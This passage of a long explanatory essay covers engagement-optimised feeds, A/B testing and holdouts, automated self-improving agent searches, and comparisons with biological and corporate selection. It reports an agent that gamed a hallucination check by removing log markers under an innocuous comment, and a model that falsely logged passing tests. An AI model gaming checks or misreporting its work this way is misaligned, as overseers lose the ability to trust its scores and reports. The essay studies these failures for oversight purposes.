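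Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side was about the same in both. This feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had chosen, so a platform with far more posts to choose from might get a different result.

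The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured each person's feeds at a single moment, so it can't show whether the anger lasts. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment with Facebook's and Instagram's rankings that found no significant effect on political polarisation after two weeks to three months.

Later work on X (formerly Twitter) suggests something similar. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and attributed the mismatch to tensions within engagement itself. Most of the evidence on regret is older. *Bonsai* (2025) reviews studies in which engagement-driven feeds encouraged use that people later regretted and showed them uncivil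 posts they said they hadn't wanted.

### Tests that end before the harm appears

An annoying layout reduces clicks on the first day, so a two-week test can catch it, but a change in habits, trust or mood may take months to show. If a harm in the video app takes six months to appear, the team will have launched about fifty more changes by then. Live tests can't be much shorter because people need time to respond. Automated search without human users doesn't have this limit.

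A long test can reverse the result of a short one. Meta's analysts, in a post quoted in *Notifications* (2023), describe an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. They suspected that the apparent trade-off between satisfaction and usage would disappear with time, so they ran the experiment for a year. Usage slowly recovered, and by the end these users were on Facebook more than those who received the normal number of notifications. A company that decided after two weeks would probably have rejected the change.

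*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on the music streaming service Pandora that varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. More ads made people listen less, and the effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have suggested.

The same mistake can happen with chat assistants. A user may enjoy a flattering answer today but trust the assistant less in a month. OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o update passed its A/B tests before the company withdrew it.

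### Holdout groups and long-term proxies

Companies' usual remedy for this problem is a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get changes for a long time. The group is a fixed baseline, like the people with last year's version in the video app. According to Kohavi and colleagues, companies base decisions on early indicators, such as how much a customer uses a free trial in its first few days, and use a holdout to see whether the long-term metrics differ.

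Google's search-ads team developed a way to measure slow changes in habits. It wanted to know whether showing people many ads, or poor ones, teaches them to ignore ads. A long test alone could not answer this, because the immediate effect of changing the ads is usually much larger than the effect on habits, and it also varies with the season. The team therefore showed both groups identical pages after the test, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned during it (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*).

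The team had to wait months for any result with this design, so it ran a second experiment alongside the first, giving the same treatment to a newly chosen set of people each day. These people had almost no experience of the treatment, so the team could compare them with the long-term group to see habits changing while the test was still running.

The team used these studies, most of which ran for about three months, to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available in a short test, mainly ad quality. Google added this prediction to its criterion for judging experiments. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. Short tests might have supported the opposite decision, since more ads bring in more money at first.

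Google's finding may not apply to social media feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82 per cent of ads increased time on the site by only 6 per cent, so Facebook has much less reason than Google had to show fewer. Replacing targeted ads with untargeted ones reduced long-run engagement, which suggests people get some value from the targeting.

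The method has limits even for Google. Three months is a long test, but people's habits and trust can take longer to change. Because each study takes so long, the model rests on few data points. The model works for changes in the number and ranking of ads, but Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the page's design much harder to predict. A new design is more likely to have side effects that no earlier study covered.

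What a company learns from a holdout also depends on what it measures. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5 per cent of its users from the day they join, a group that had grown to roughly 14.5 million people by 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these users with everyone else and found that people who saw ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. The researchers also offered people money to give up Facebook for a month. The typical price was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A company could therefore reach different conclusions about the effect of ads depending on which measure it used.

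The survey also covered only users who had been active in the past month, so it may have missed some of the people ads harmed most, such as those who had left Facebook because of the ads. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta or had worked there during the study.

Comparing users with the no-ads group cannot show the effects of a change like MSI, because the two groups differ only in their ads. Comparing them with a group kept on the old ranking would still have missed part of the harm, because the Polish party wrote its posts for the ranking that most people had, and both groups would have read the same negative posts. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a similar limitation for ads, where tests that randomise users are unsuited to measuring effects on advertisers and publishers.

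The company also has to act on what it finds. Google's results gave it a business reason to show fewer ads, whereas Facebook's survey results conflicted with the growth in engagement it wanted. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people. Their reflections suggest that platforms keep using engagement metrics because those metrics suit their incentives, even where they don't reflect what users value.

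## How fast does automated search over prompts, code and agents run?

Evolutionary search can run continuously because, unlike a live A/B test, it doesn't have to wait for users. A language model writes a new variant, a program scores it on a fixed set of tasks, and the next cycle starts at once. In two well-documented cases, the search produced a new variant every two to four hours for a week or more.

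### The loop

Most of these programs run some version of the same loop:

```
archive = [first version and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick a version from the archive, favouring high scorers
    child  = have a language model change the parent
    score  = run the child on the test tasks
    if the child passes the rule for keeping versions:
        add the child and its score to the archive
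return the highest scorer in the archive
```

This is the furniture shop's weekly routine with a language model in place of the staff and a scoring program in place of the customers. The main addition is the archive, which can keep losing prompts in case a later change makes them useful, whereas the shop deleted them.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is an early example of automated search over programs. Language models often produce plausible but incorrect answers, so Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues paired one with an automatic evaluator and beat the best-known results on some important problems (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, also evolves populations of programs.

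The loop also works on prompts. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) that evolving prompts with a search method called GEPA can outperform reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself by rewarding good answers. Another method, Promptbreeder, also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to change a prompt. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues was a prompt search too, in which variants were dropped when they went bankrupt.

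Automated search over agents usually leaves the model unchanged and modifies the scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts, tests and task breakdown around the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the model to a pair of hands and the scaffold to the workshop.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

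The system started from one coding agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each cycle, a separate model read the log of a task that a parent agent had failed and suggested one improvement, which the parent then wrote into its own code. The system tried the resulting child on ten tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. It discarded children that could no longer edit code, tested the rest on 50 more tasks, and tested only the strongest on a further 140.

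The rule for choosing parents favours high scorers without shutting out the others. Each agent gets a weight of

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them gets 0.047, so the program picks it about a tenth as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be picked.

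The SWE-bench run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or one every 4.2 hours. Two cycles ran at a time, so each took more than eight hours. The run cost about $22,000, or $275 per agent. Only 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, but the best one solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. Most of the improvements were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and try again when its answer had changed only the test files.

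Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. When every change built on the latest working version, with no archive, the best agent reached 23 per cent. When the original agent wrote all the changes, so that improved agents could not write further improvements, the best agent reached 39 per cent. Always picking the highest scorer as the parent gave 39.7 per cent. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, ended with similar scores, so the advantage is probably not just luck.

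The best agent solved 38 per cent of the small set of Polyglot tasks used for selection, but only 30.7 per cent of the whole benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the small set was not noticeably easier. Some of the best agent's apparent gain was probably luck that the search selected for, the same winner's curse that occurs in A/B testing.

### AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco, runs one search inside another. In the inner search, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. In the outer search, another agent rewrites the research agent. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer search grades it on held-out data that it never sees. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade on that data.

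In eight days, the outer search proposed 99 rewrites, one every 1.9 hours on average, and kept seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The grade also rose in two repeat runs, but they kept only two and four rewrites. The final version from the main run matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a task unlike any used for selection.

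| | Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench run | AIDE², main run |
|---|---|---|
| New versions proposed | 80, two at a time | 99 |
| Elapsed time | about 2 weeks | 8 days |
| Average time between new versions | 4.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Versions kept | about 41 (all that could still edit code) | 7 (only those that beat the current best) |
| Cost | about $22,000 | total not stated |
| Score | 20 to 50 per cent of tasks solved | hidden grade of 0.703 to 0.778 |

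Cycle time depends mostly on scoring. In AIDE², testing a rewrite costs far more than writing it, so Srikanth and colleagues used an expensive model for the rewrites and a cheap one, Gemini 3 Flash, to run the agents being tested. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring one agent on 60 tasks cost $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, which used a cheaper model. A search with cheaper or shorter tests can run many more cycles for the same money, but shorter tests are noisier. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky score can make a worse version the base for all later ones.

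These gains came without changing the underlying model, and they can be larger than the gain from switching to a better one. On a benchmark of programming-contest problems, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the evolved scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold and the same budget. The scaffold mattered less on a machine-learning benchmark. An auditor who checked only which dated model snapshot a company was using would miss these changes.

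It is less clear whether such a loop speeds itself up. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by running the outer search three times with an evolved agent in charge and three times with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final score of 0.780 after about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent got close to its final score of 0.782 after about 40. The runs varied too much to show which agent was better. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing.

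### Ten thousand agents at once

A search can also go faster by trying many things at the same time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Their proof shows that a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, can form in finite time under a smooth external force. According to OpenAI's account, reported in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked at once, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They had a solution after about 88 hours and spent another 17 checking it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

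If all the agents ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. But the agents ran in parallel, and improvements that build on one another have to happen in order, so no chain of improvements in this search can have lasted longer than 88 hours. For oversight, drift builds up along a chain, while the number of parallel attempts determines how much there is to read. Here nobody had to read the failed attempts, because Lean can check whether a finished proof is correct, which is a much stronger test than most scores provide.

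### How an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a well-documented case of cheating. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when none had run. The fake log became part of the agent's history, so the agent later treated its code as tested. Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, describes the case in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

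Zhang and colleagues ran the search again for 150 cycles to see if it could stop agents from inventing tool calls. Their program put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that invented a tool call would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text was a sign of a fake. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points on each, one for a log without fakes and one for using tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

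Agent 96 scored 1.67, and the researchers judged that it had partly solved the problem. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. The change that produced it replaced the marked log entries with a neater format without markers, so the model had none to copy and the check found no fakes. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which would look like tidying up to anyone who didn't know what the markers were for.

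A real fix would also have earned a high score, so the score alone couldn't expose the cheat. The archive could, because it stores every agent with its parent and the exact lines that changed between them. Comparing the two versions would show that the marker lines were gone, and the lineage had only two modifications to check. Sakana AI says this record let the researchers catch the problem quickly, but doesn't say how many hours or days it took. OpenAI had no equivalent record in August 2024, when it couldn't say exactly how the new GPT-4o's answers differed from the old one's. Training changes a model's internal numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads changed lines of code.

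The record is useful only if someone looks at it, and the incident could easily have been worse. The usual rule for choosing parents excludes agents with perfect scores because they can't improve further, so agent 114 probably had no descendants. An agent that reached 1.67 by cheating would have been a favoured parent, and its descendants would have inherited the broken detector.

Hiding the evaluation helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when the agents could read the checking code. In AIDE², about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current version on the public score and were kept out by the hidden grade.

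AIDE² also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, then checked whether the speed-up survived when the code ran inside a real training program. The starting agent's code failed this check in 55 per cent of 38 cases and the final agent's in 32 per cent, although the search had never selected agents for passing it. The engineers' agent failed in 39 per cent, only three more cases than the final agent. One possible cause of the improvement is an instruction that the search added to every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that a hidden test would score its work and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. The study doesn't show which rewrite was responsible.

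The final AIDE² agent also changed how its own work was scored. One task's hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch to stop this. Srikanth and colleagues call the patch a repair, which seems right. Agent 114 had also changed how it was measured, and both edits probably raised a score, so someone had to read the code to know that agent 114's edit was a cheat and the final agent's was a repair.

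### What people still do

In both systems, people wrote the test, and the agents could not rewrite the rule for choosing between versions. Zhengyao Jiang, one of the researchers behind AIDE², said in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that automating the search moves engineers towards designing the evaluations that agents optimise against. His company sells this kind of automation, but the marker incident supports his claim, since the weak point was a test that people had designed. A mistake in the test also does more harm as search gets cheaper, because Lo and Zhao show mathematically that extra search towards a wrong target only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner.

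AI systems may take over this part of the job. Srikanth and colleagues cite newer systems that can rewrite the routine that proposes changes, and one that evolves the evaluators together with the agents they score.

Der Spiegel (2026) reported that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line. That describes ordinary software work better than AIDE², which chose its own rewrites for eight days. But AIDE² kept fewer than one rewrite a day, so a person could have read each one before the next arrived. Understanding the rewrites is harder, because Srikanth and colleagues say the evolved agents are complex and it is unclear which components matter and which are left over from earlier steps. For example, one rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores. When the researchers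 replayed it on the outside benchmarks, they found it had never changed a choice, yet each later version would have inherited it.

People also decide when a run ends and whether anyone uses the winner. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits, and did not use the evolved agents on real projects. That gave them time to find agent 114 before it could do any harm. By contrast, Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task, so the new version is in use before anyone could review it.

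## How do these cycles compare with biological generations and company lifetimes?

AIDE² proposed a new version of its research agent every 1.9 hours, which is faster than most bacteria divide outside the laboratory. Such comparisons matter because the outrunning hypothesis depends on the number of generations. But they can mislead, because the same bacterium may divide in 20 minutes or in 15 hours, and some populations with short generations hardly change.

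### Measuring a generation

The 20-minute figure is for the gut bacterium *E. coli* in a laboratory, with oxygen and plenty of food. Bacterial division is hard to observe in the wild, so *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates its rate from mutations. Dividing the number of mutations a species accumulates per year in nature by the number it acquires per division in the laboratory gives the number of divisions per year. For *E. coli* this is about 570, or one every 15 hours.

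The estimate is rough, with a standard error of almost eight hours. It assumes that bacteria mutate at the same rate per division in the wild as in the lab. Stress in the wild probably raises that rate, which would make the true time longer. For *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects people with cystic fibrosis, the method gives 2.3 hours, within the range of 1.9 to 2.4 hours that a separate method based on the contents of the cells gave in one patient. The median across all bacteria is about seven hours.

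A laboratory line of fruit flies used in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* (Brändén and De Lisle, 2026) has passed through more than 500 generations since the mid-1990s, or about one every three weeks. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* that human generations averaged 26.9 years, based on the kinds of mutation that older and younger parents pass on.

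Companies don't reproduce, so the table gives the time it takes for half of them to disappear. The last column assumes that each pace holds for ten years, though no AI search has yet run that long.

| What repeats | Cycle time | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in the laboratory, ideal conditions | 20 minutes | 263,000 generations |
| *E. coli* in the gut of healthy mice | 76 minutes | 69,000 generations |
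| AIDE², one proposed rewrite | 1.9 hours | 45,000 rewrites |
| *P. aeruginosa* in a patient | 2.3 hours | 38,000 generations |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one new agent | over 8 hours, two at a time | up to 21,000 agents |
| *E. coli* in the wild | 15 hours | 5,800 generations |
| Live A/B test | 1 to 2 weeks | 260 to 520 tests in a row |
| Fruit flies in the laboratory | about 3 weeks | 170 generations |
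| Gemini Flash, latest releases | 20 to 23 days | 170 releases |
| Claude Opus, latest releases | 56 days | 65 releases |
| Listed North American companies | about 10 years for half to disappear | half disappear |
| Humans | 26.9 years | just over a third of a generation |
| Britain's 100 largest listed companies | about 35 years for half to drop out | about 18 drop out |

Google's small models currently turn over at the same rate as generations of laboratory fruit flies. A cycle of automated search takes about as long as a generation of bacteria in a body. All the AI cycles are far shorter than the lifetimes of the companies that run them.

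### How long companies last

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) is the standard measurement of company lifetimes. It covers 26,561 publicly traded companies in a financial database from 1950 to 2009, counting a company as born when it first reported sales and dead when it stopped. Among companies that were born and died within those years, half were gone after seven years, but that figure is too low because it leaves out companies still alive at the end. A better method, dividing the number of deaths by the total years all the companies lived, gives a death rate of 5.8 per cent a year and a half-life of almost 12 years. Two other methods give between 10 and 11 years, so the usual summary is "about a decade".

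A company's risk of disappearing in any given year was roughly the same however long it had been listed, whether five years or forty.

About half of new companies die within five years. Very large companies last longer. According to *On the Mortality of Companies*, 53 of the original 1984 members of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, were missing from it in 2021.

Most of these deaths are not failures, so a half-life of ten years does not mean that markets replace bad companies with good ones about once a decade. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of the deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. A company that a rival buys often carries on inside the buyer, with many of its staff and habits. With a ten-year half-life, about 6.7 per cent of companies disappear each year, and only about one in 190 goes bankrupt or into liquidation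 each year. The true number may be higher, since the database gives no specific cause for 28 per cent of deaths.

Markets could also select by growth, if efficient companies took customers from inefficient ones. Economists often write this as

Δs = f(π − Π) × s,

where s is a company's market share, π is its productivity, Π is the industry average and f is a function that rises with the gap between them. A company above the average should gain share, and one below it should lose share. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested this on 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found only a weak effect. Industries became more productive mainly because companies improved, and much less because better companies displaced worse ones. Large differences between rivals persist in the same industry. A British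 manufacturer one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as one the same distance below.

New companies might face harsher selection. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. More productive businesses were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the difference in survival, and profitability had no significant effect.

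Companies therefore adapt mostly by changing their routines, and one company can go through thousands of AI selection cycles without being replaced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released more than thirty models in the four lineages described earlier, and all three are still in business. If a company selects its products by a bad proxy metric, competitors are unlikely to drive it out of business quickly. At Facebook, the pressure to change the 2018 ranking came from surveys, staff and journalists.

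### Why a short generation is not fast adaptation

How fast a population adapts depends on its generation time, its size, how much useful variation it contains, how strongly selection acts and how reliably offspring inherit what helped their parents. A shorter generation time doesn't guarantee faster adaptation. Barroso-Batista, Demengeot and Gordo (2015), in *Adaptive immunity increases the pace and predictability of evolutionary change*, put *E. coli* into the guts of healthy mice and of mice that lacked the immune cells called lymphocytes. The bacteria adapted more slowly in the immune-deficient mice, even though they divided every 66 minutes there and every 76 minutes in the healthy mice. Population sizes and mutation rates were about the same in both groups.

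The difference was in the strength of selection. One helpful mutation gave its carriers an advantage of 0.068 per hour in healthy mice and 0.03 in immune-deficient ones. At those rates, the ratio of mutants to the original strain grows about fivefold a day in healthy mice and twofold in immune-deficient ones. The other bacteria in the gut seem to be the cause, because when the two kinds of mice lived together for a month and their gut bacteria mixed, the advantage was 0.05 per hour in both.

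Elephants breed slowly but can evolve quickly. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, armies on both sides killed elephants in Gorongosa National Park for ivory. Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants*, compared old film and photographs with recent surveys. The population fell from 2,542 in 1972 to 242 in 2000, and the share of females without tusks rose from 18.5 to 50.9 per cent. Over those 28 years, tuskless females survived at about five times the rate of tusked ones.

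That jump needed no births. Some females already lacked tusks before the war, and deaths among the living elephants raised their share. Inheritance then undid part of the jump, because only about half of a tuskless mother's daughters are tuskless, and the sons who inherit the trait apparently die before birth. Among females born after the war, 33 per cent had no tusks, still well above the old level. Something similar can happen when a provider retires an AI model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, its users moved to a newer model without anyone producing a new variant.

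Fruit flies, by contrast, breed quickly and vary a lot in wing shape, but the shape has barely changed across the fly family in millions of years. According to *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, species differ in wing shape about 10,000 times less than chance mutation alone would predict, even if flies bred only once a year. Brändén and De Lisle offer an explanation from mating tests with 1,806 flies. Flies with unusual wing shapes, especially males, had fewer offspring, so selection kept pulling the population back towards the average.

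Brändén and De Lisle doubt that the wings were the reason, since 29 flies with a missing wing vein did no worse than the rest. More probably, the genes that alter the wing also do harm elsewhere in the body. Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, thinks that selection on size alone could hold the shape steady. Brändén and De Lisle's model fits the fly family only if breeding populations are small, from about 140 to 5,000 flies, but some estimates for the species exceed a million. In both accounts, selection keeps the wing shape the same. Automatic stops in A/B testing can have a similar effect, but they protect only what the company measures.

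Useful variation can also run short. In the biologist Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, researchers move twelve populations of *E. coli* to fresh food every day. According to *Bacterial Evolution in High-Osmolarity Environments*, the populations' fitness rose quickly for about 2,000 generations, or ten months, then much more slowly, although the daily routine never changed. AIDE² may have followed the same pattern, since it kept two of its first six rewrites and only five of the next 93.

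### What makes an AI cycle different from a generation

An AI lineage resembles a company more than an animal in that it can pass on what it learns, whereas animals do not pass on learning through their genes. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o further and released the result, the new snapshot began with what the old one had learned. Every later version of AIDE² likewise kept the reminder about the hidden test. Learning can also be transferred between lineages, which is why Anthropic's filters block attempts to copy Claude Fable 5's abilities into a rival model.

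AI variants are also designed, whereas bacterial mutations aren't aimed at any problem. *E. coli* miscopies about one DNA letter in four billion, and it has about 4.6 million letters, so only about one new cell in 850 carries such a mutation. Lenski's bacteria can still adapt because each flask holds some 500 million of them at the end of the day. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each change was aimed at a task that an agent had failed, and 80 new agents were enough to more than double the score. One AI cycle can therefore achieve as much as a great many bacterial generations, so the table understates how fast AI systems can change. Designed changes can still cause faults, though, and many of those agents could no longer edit code.

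A helpful gene has to spread from parent to offspring. In healthy mice, the mutation with an advantage of 0.068 per hour would need more than eight days, or about 160 divisions, to go from one cell in a million to half the population. The video app gives the winning ranking, along with any faults it has, to every user after a single test. Tusked elephants survived the war alongside tuskless ones, but after a full launch nobody still uses the old ranking unless the company has kept a holdout group.

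Finally, people can bring back an old version of an AI system. Biologists can do this with organisms only in special cases. Lenski's laboratory freezes a sample of each bacterial population every 500 generations, or about 75 days, and the cells can be revived later, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the laboratory froze the whole experiment at 73,500 generations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can bring back the earlier elephant population of Gorongosa, where tusklessness stayed common among females born after the war.

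A software rollback can take an hour, as it did at the furniture shop, if someone has kept the old version. But it restores only the software. If Facebook had gone back to its 2017 ranking, the Polish party's staff would still have known how to write for the newer one, and users would have kept any habits they had formed since.

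## How much can change before an overseer reacts?

A software rollback may take an hour, but a harmful variant can spread for weeks before anyone orders one. How far it spreads depends on its selection advantage, the cycle time and the overseer's reaction time. For variants that spread by copying, a single formula combines these three quantities.

Suppose a company's 1,000 support teams each choose a prompt for their chat assistant from a shared library. One prompt makes the assistant promise unapproved refunds. Customers rate those chats highly, so more teams copy the prompt in each cycle. When head office first notices the problem, 100 teams use this prompt and 900 use others, so the odds of a team using it are 1 to 9.

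The selection advantage, s, measures how fast those odds grow. Each cycle multiplies them by e^s, where e is about 2.718. If s is 0.1, one cycle multiplies the odds by 1.105 and takes the prompt from 10 per cent of teams to 10.9 per cent. The helpful *E. coli* mutation in healthy mice had an advantage of about 0.09 per division. If two variants grow exponentially without affecting each other, s is the difference between their growth rates, as *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* shows for two competing lines of cancer cells.

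A reaction time of R contains R/T cycles of length T, so

log-odds at the end = log-odds at the start + sR/T,

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, explain why biologists should prefer this scale. A variant's share of the population follows an S-shaped curve, so a straight line drawn through it gives bad forecasts. The logarithm of the share overestimates growth once the variant is common. The log-odds typically rise in nearly a straight line.

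### The worked example

Head office takes 30 days from noticing the refund prompt to removing it. If teams compare prompts daily, the log-odds of a team using it rise by 0.1 × 30 = 3 in that time. This multiplies the odds by about 20 and raises the share of teams using the prompt from 10 to 69 per cent. If teams compare prompts weekly, the log-odds rise by only 0.43, and the share reaches 15 per cent. The table gives the share for other reaction times and includes two-hour cycles, roughly the pace of AIDE².

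| Time from notice to removal | Weekly cycles | Daily cycles | Two-hour cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 15 days | 12% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 5 days | 11% | 15% | 98% |
| 1 day | 10% | 11% | 27% |

The formula spreads each cycle's change evenly over its days. Counting only the four complete weekly cycles in 30 days gives 14 per cent instead of 15.

Halving the reaction time reduces the growth in the odds to its square root. With daily cycles, the odds then grow 4.5-fold instead of 20-fold, and the share stops at 33 per cent. Doubling the cycle time or halving the advantage would have the same effect on the odds and the share. Halving the reaction time also cuts the harm by more than half, because use of the faulty prompt is highest in the last days. With daily cycles, teams use it for a total of about 10,700 team-days over 30 days, compared with 3,000 over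 15 days. With weekly cycles, the total falls from about 3,650 team-days to 1,650, a reduction of only slightly more than half.

The prompt takes 22 cycles to spread from 10 per cent of the teams to half. That is five months with weekly cycles, three weeks with daily ones and less than two days with two-hour ones. With two-hour cycles, more than a quarter of the teams will already be using the prompt even if overseers respond in a day.

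When a company gives each winner to everyone at once, as the video app does, the share goes straight to 100 per cent, so the formula does not apply. The useful number is then R/T, the number of later cycles that build on the fault.

### Why the number of cycles is not enough

Oversight can still work when R is longer than T. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this situation "control lag", meaning that consequential changes to deployed systems arrive faster than people can assess them and respond. The paper notes that existing restrictions may already cover a change, and that a company can postpone deployment until it is ready. The size of the changes matters too. If the refund prompt had an advantage of 0.001, thirty daily cycles would take it from 10 per cent of teams to only 10.3 per cent.

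The comparison between daily and weekly cycles also assumes that s stays at 0.1 per cycle when the cycle is shorter. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns biologists against the similar mistake of comparing an advantage per hour in bacteria with an advantage per day in worms. Six of the nine articles Chevin tabulated reported only a ratio of growth rates, which is not enough to calculate the advantage.

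For AI systems, whether a shorter cycle reduces the advantage per cycle depends on where the evidence comes from. When teams choose prompts based on customer ratings, a day provides about a seventh as much evidence as a week. The advantage per cycle might shrink by about the same factor, and daily comparisons would then spread a prompt no faster than weekly ones. An automated scoring program doesn't have to wait for customers, so it can run as many test tasks in two hours as it would have run in a week, and s can stay the same while T shrinks. The formula therefore gives more reason to worry about automated search than about live tests on users.

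### Lineages that learn

The refund prompt grows more popular but never changes, whereas AI lineages can also change their behaviour from one cycle to the next. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, published a model that compares adaptation by selection alone with two faster kinds.

In each generation, every member of a large population makes one of two choices, and the environment rewards the same choice for everybody. Only members who made that choice reproduce. Suppose the first choice is rewarded 60 per cent of the time. A lineage whose members all make the first choice dies out the first time the second is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60 per cent of its members making the first choice and 40 per cent making the second.

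Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses, per generation, by dividing its members differently. If p is the probability that the first choice wins and f is the share of members who make it, then

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Regret is zero when f equals p. Near that point, doubling the mismatch roughly quadruples the regret.

In Lo and Zhao's example, the environment changes so that p goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Almost the whole population still has the old behaviour, with f at 0.4. Its regret is therefore 0.081, which means it grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. One member in 10,000 already has the new ideal behaviour. The researchers ran 200,000 simulations to find how many generations it takes to cut the regret to 1 per cent of its starting value, which requires the population's average behaviour to move from 0.40 to about 0.58.

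Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours never change, and the better-adapted type has to crowd out the rest. This takes about 145 generations in simulation. The better type must grow from one in 10,000 to about 90 per cent, a rise of 11.4 in log-odds. With s at 0.081, the formula gives 11.4 divided by 0.081, or about 141 generations. The simulated figure is slightly higher because the log-odds move in steps of 0.4, and the last step usually overshoots the target.

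Under Lamarckian evolution, members also learn and pass on what they have learned. In each generation, the poorly adapted lineage closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the ideal. This takes about 22 generations.

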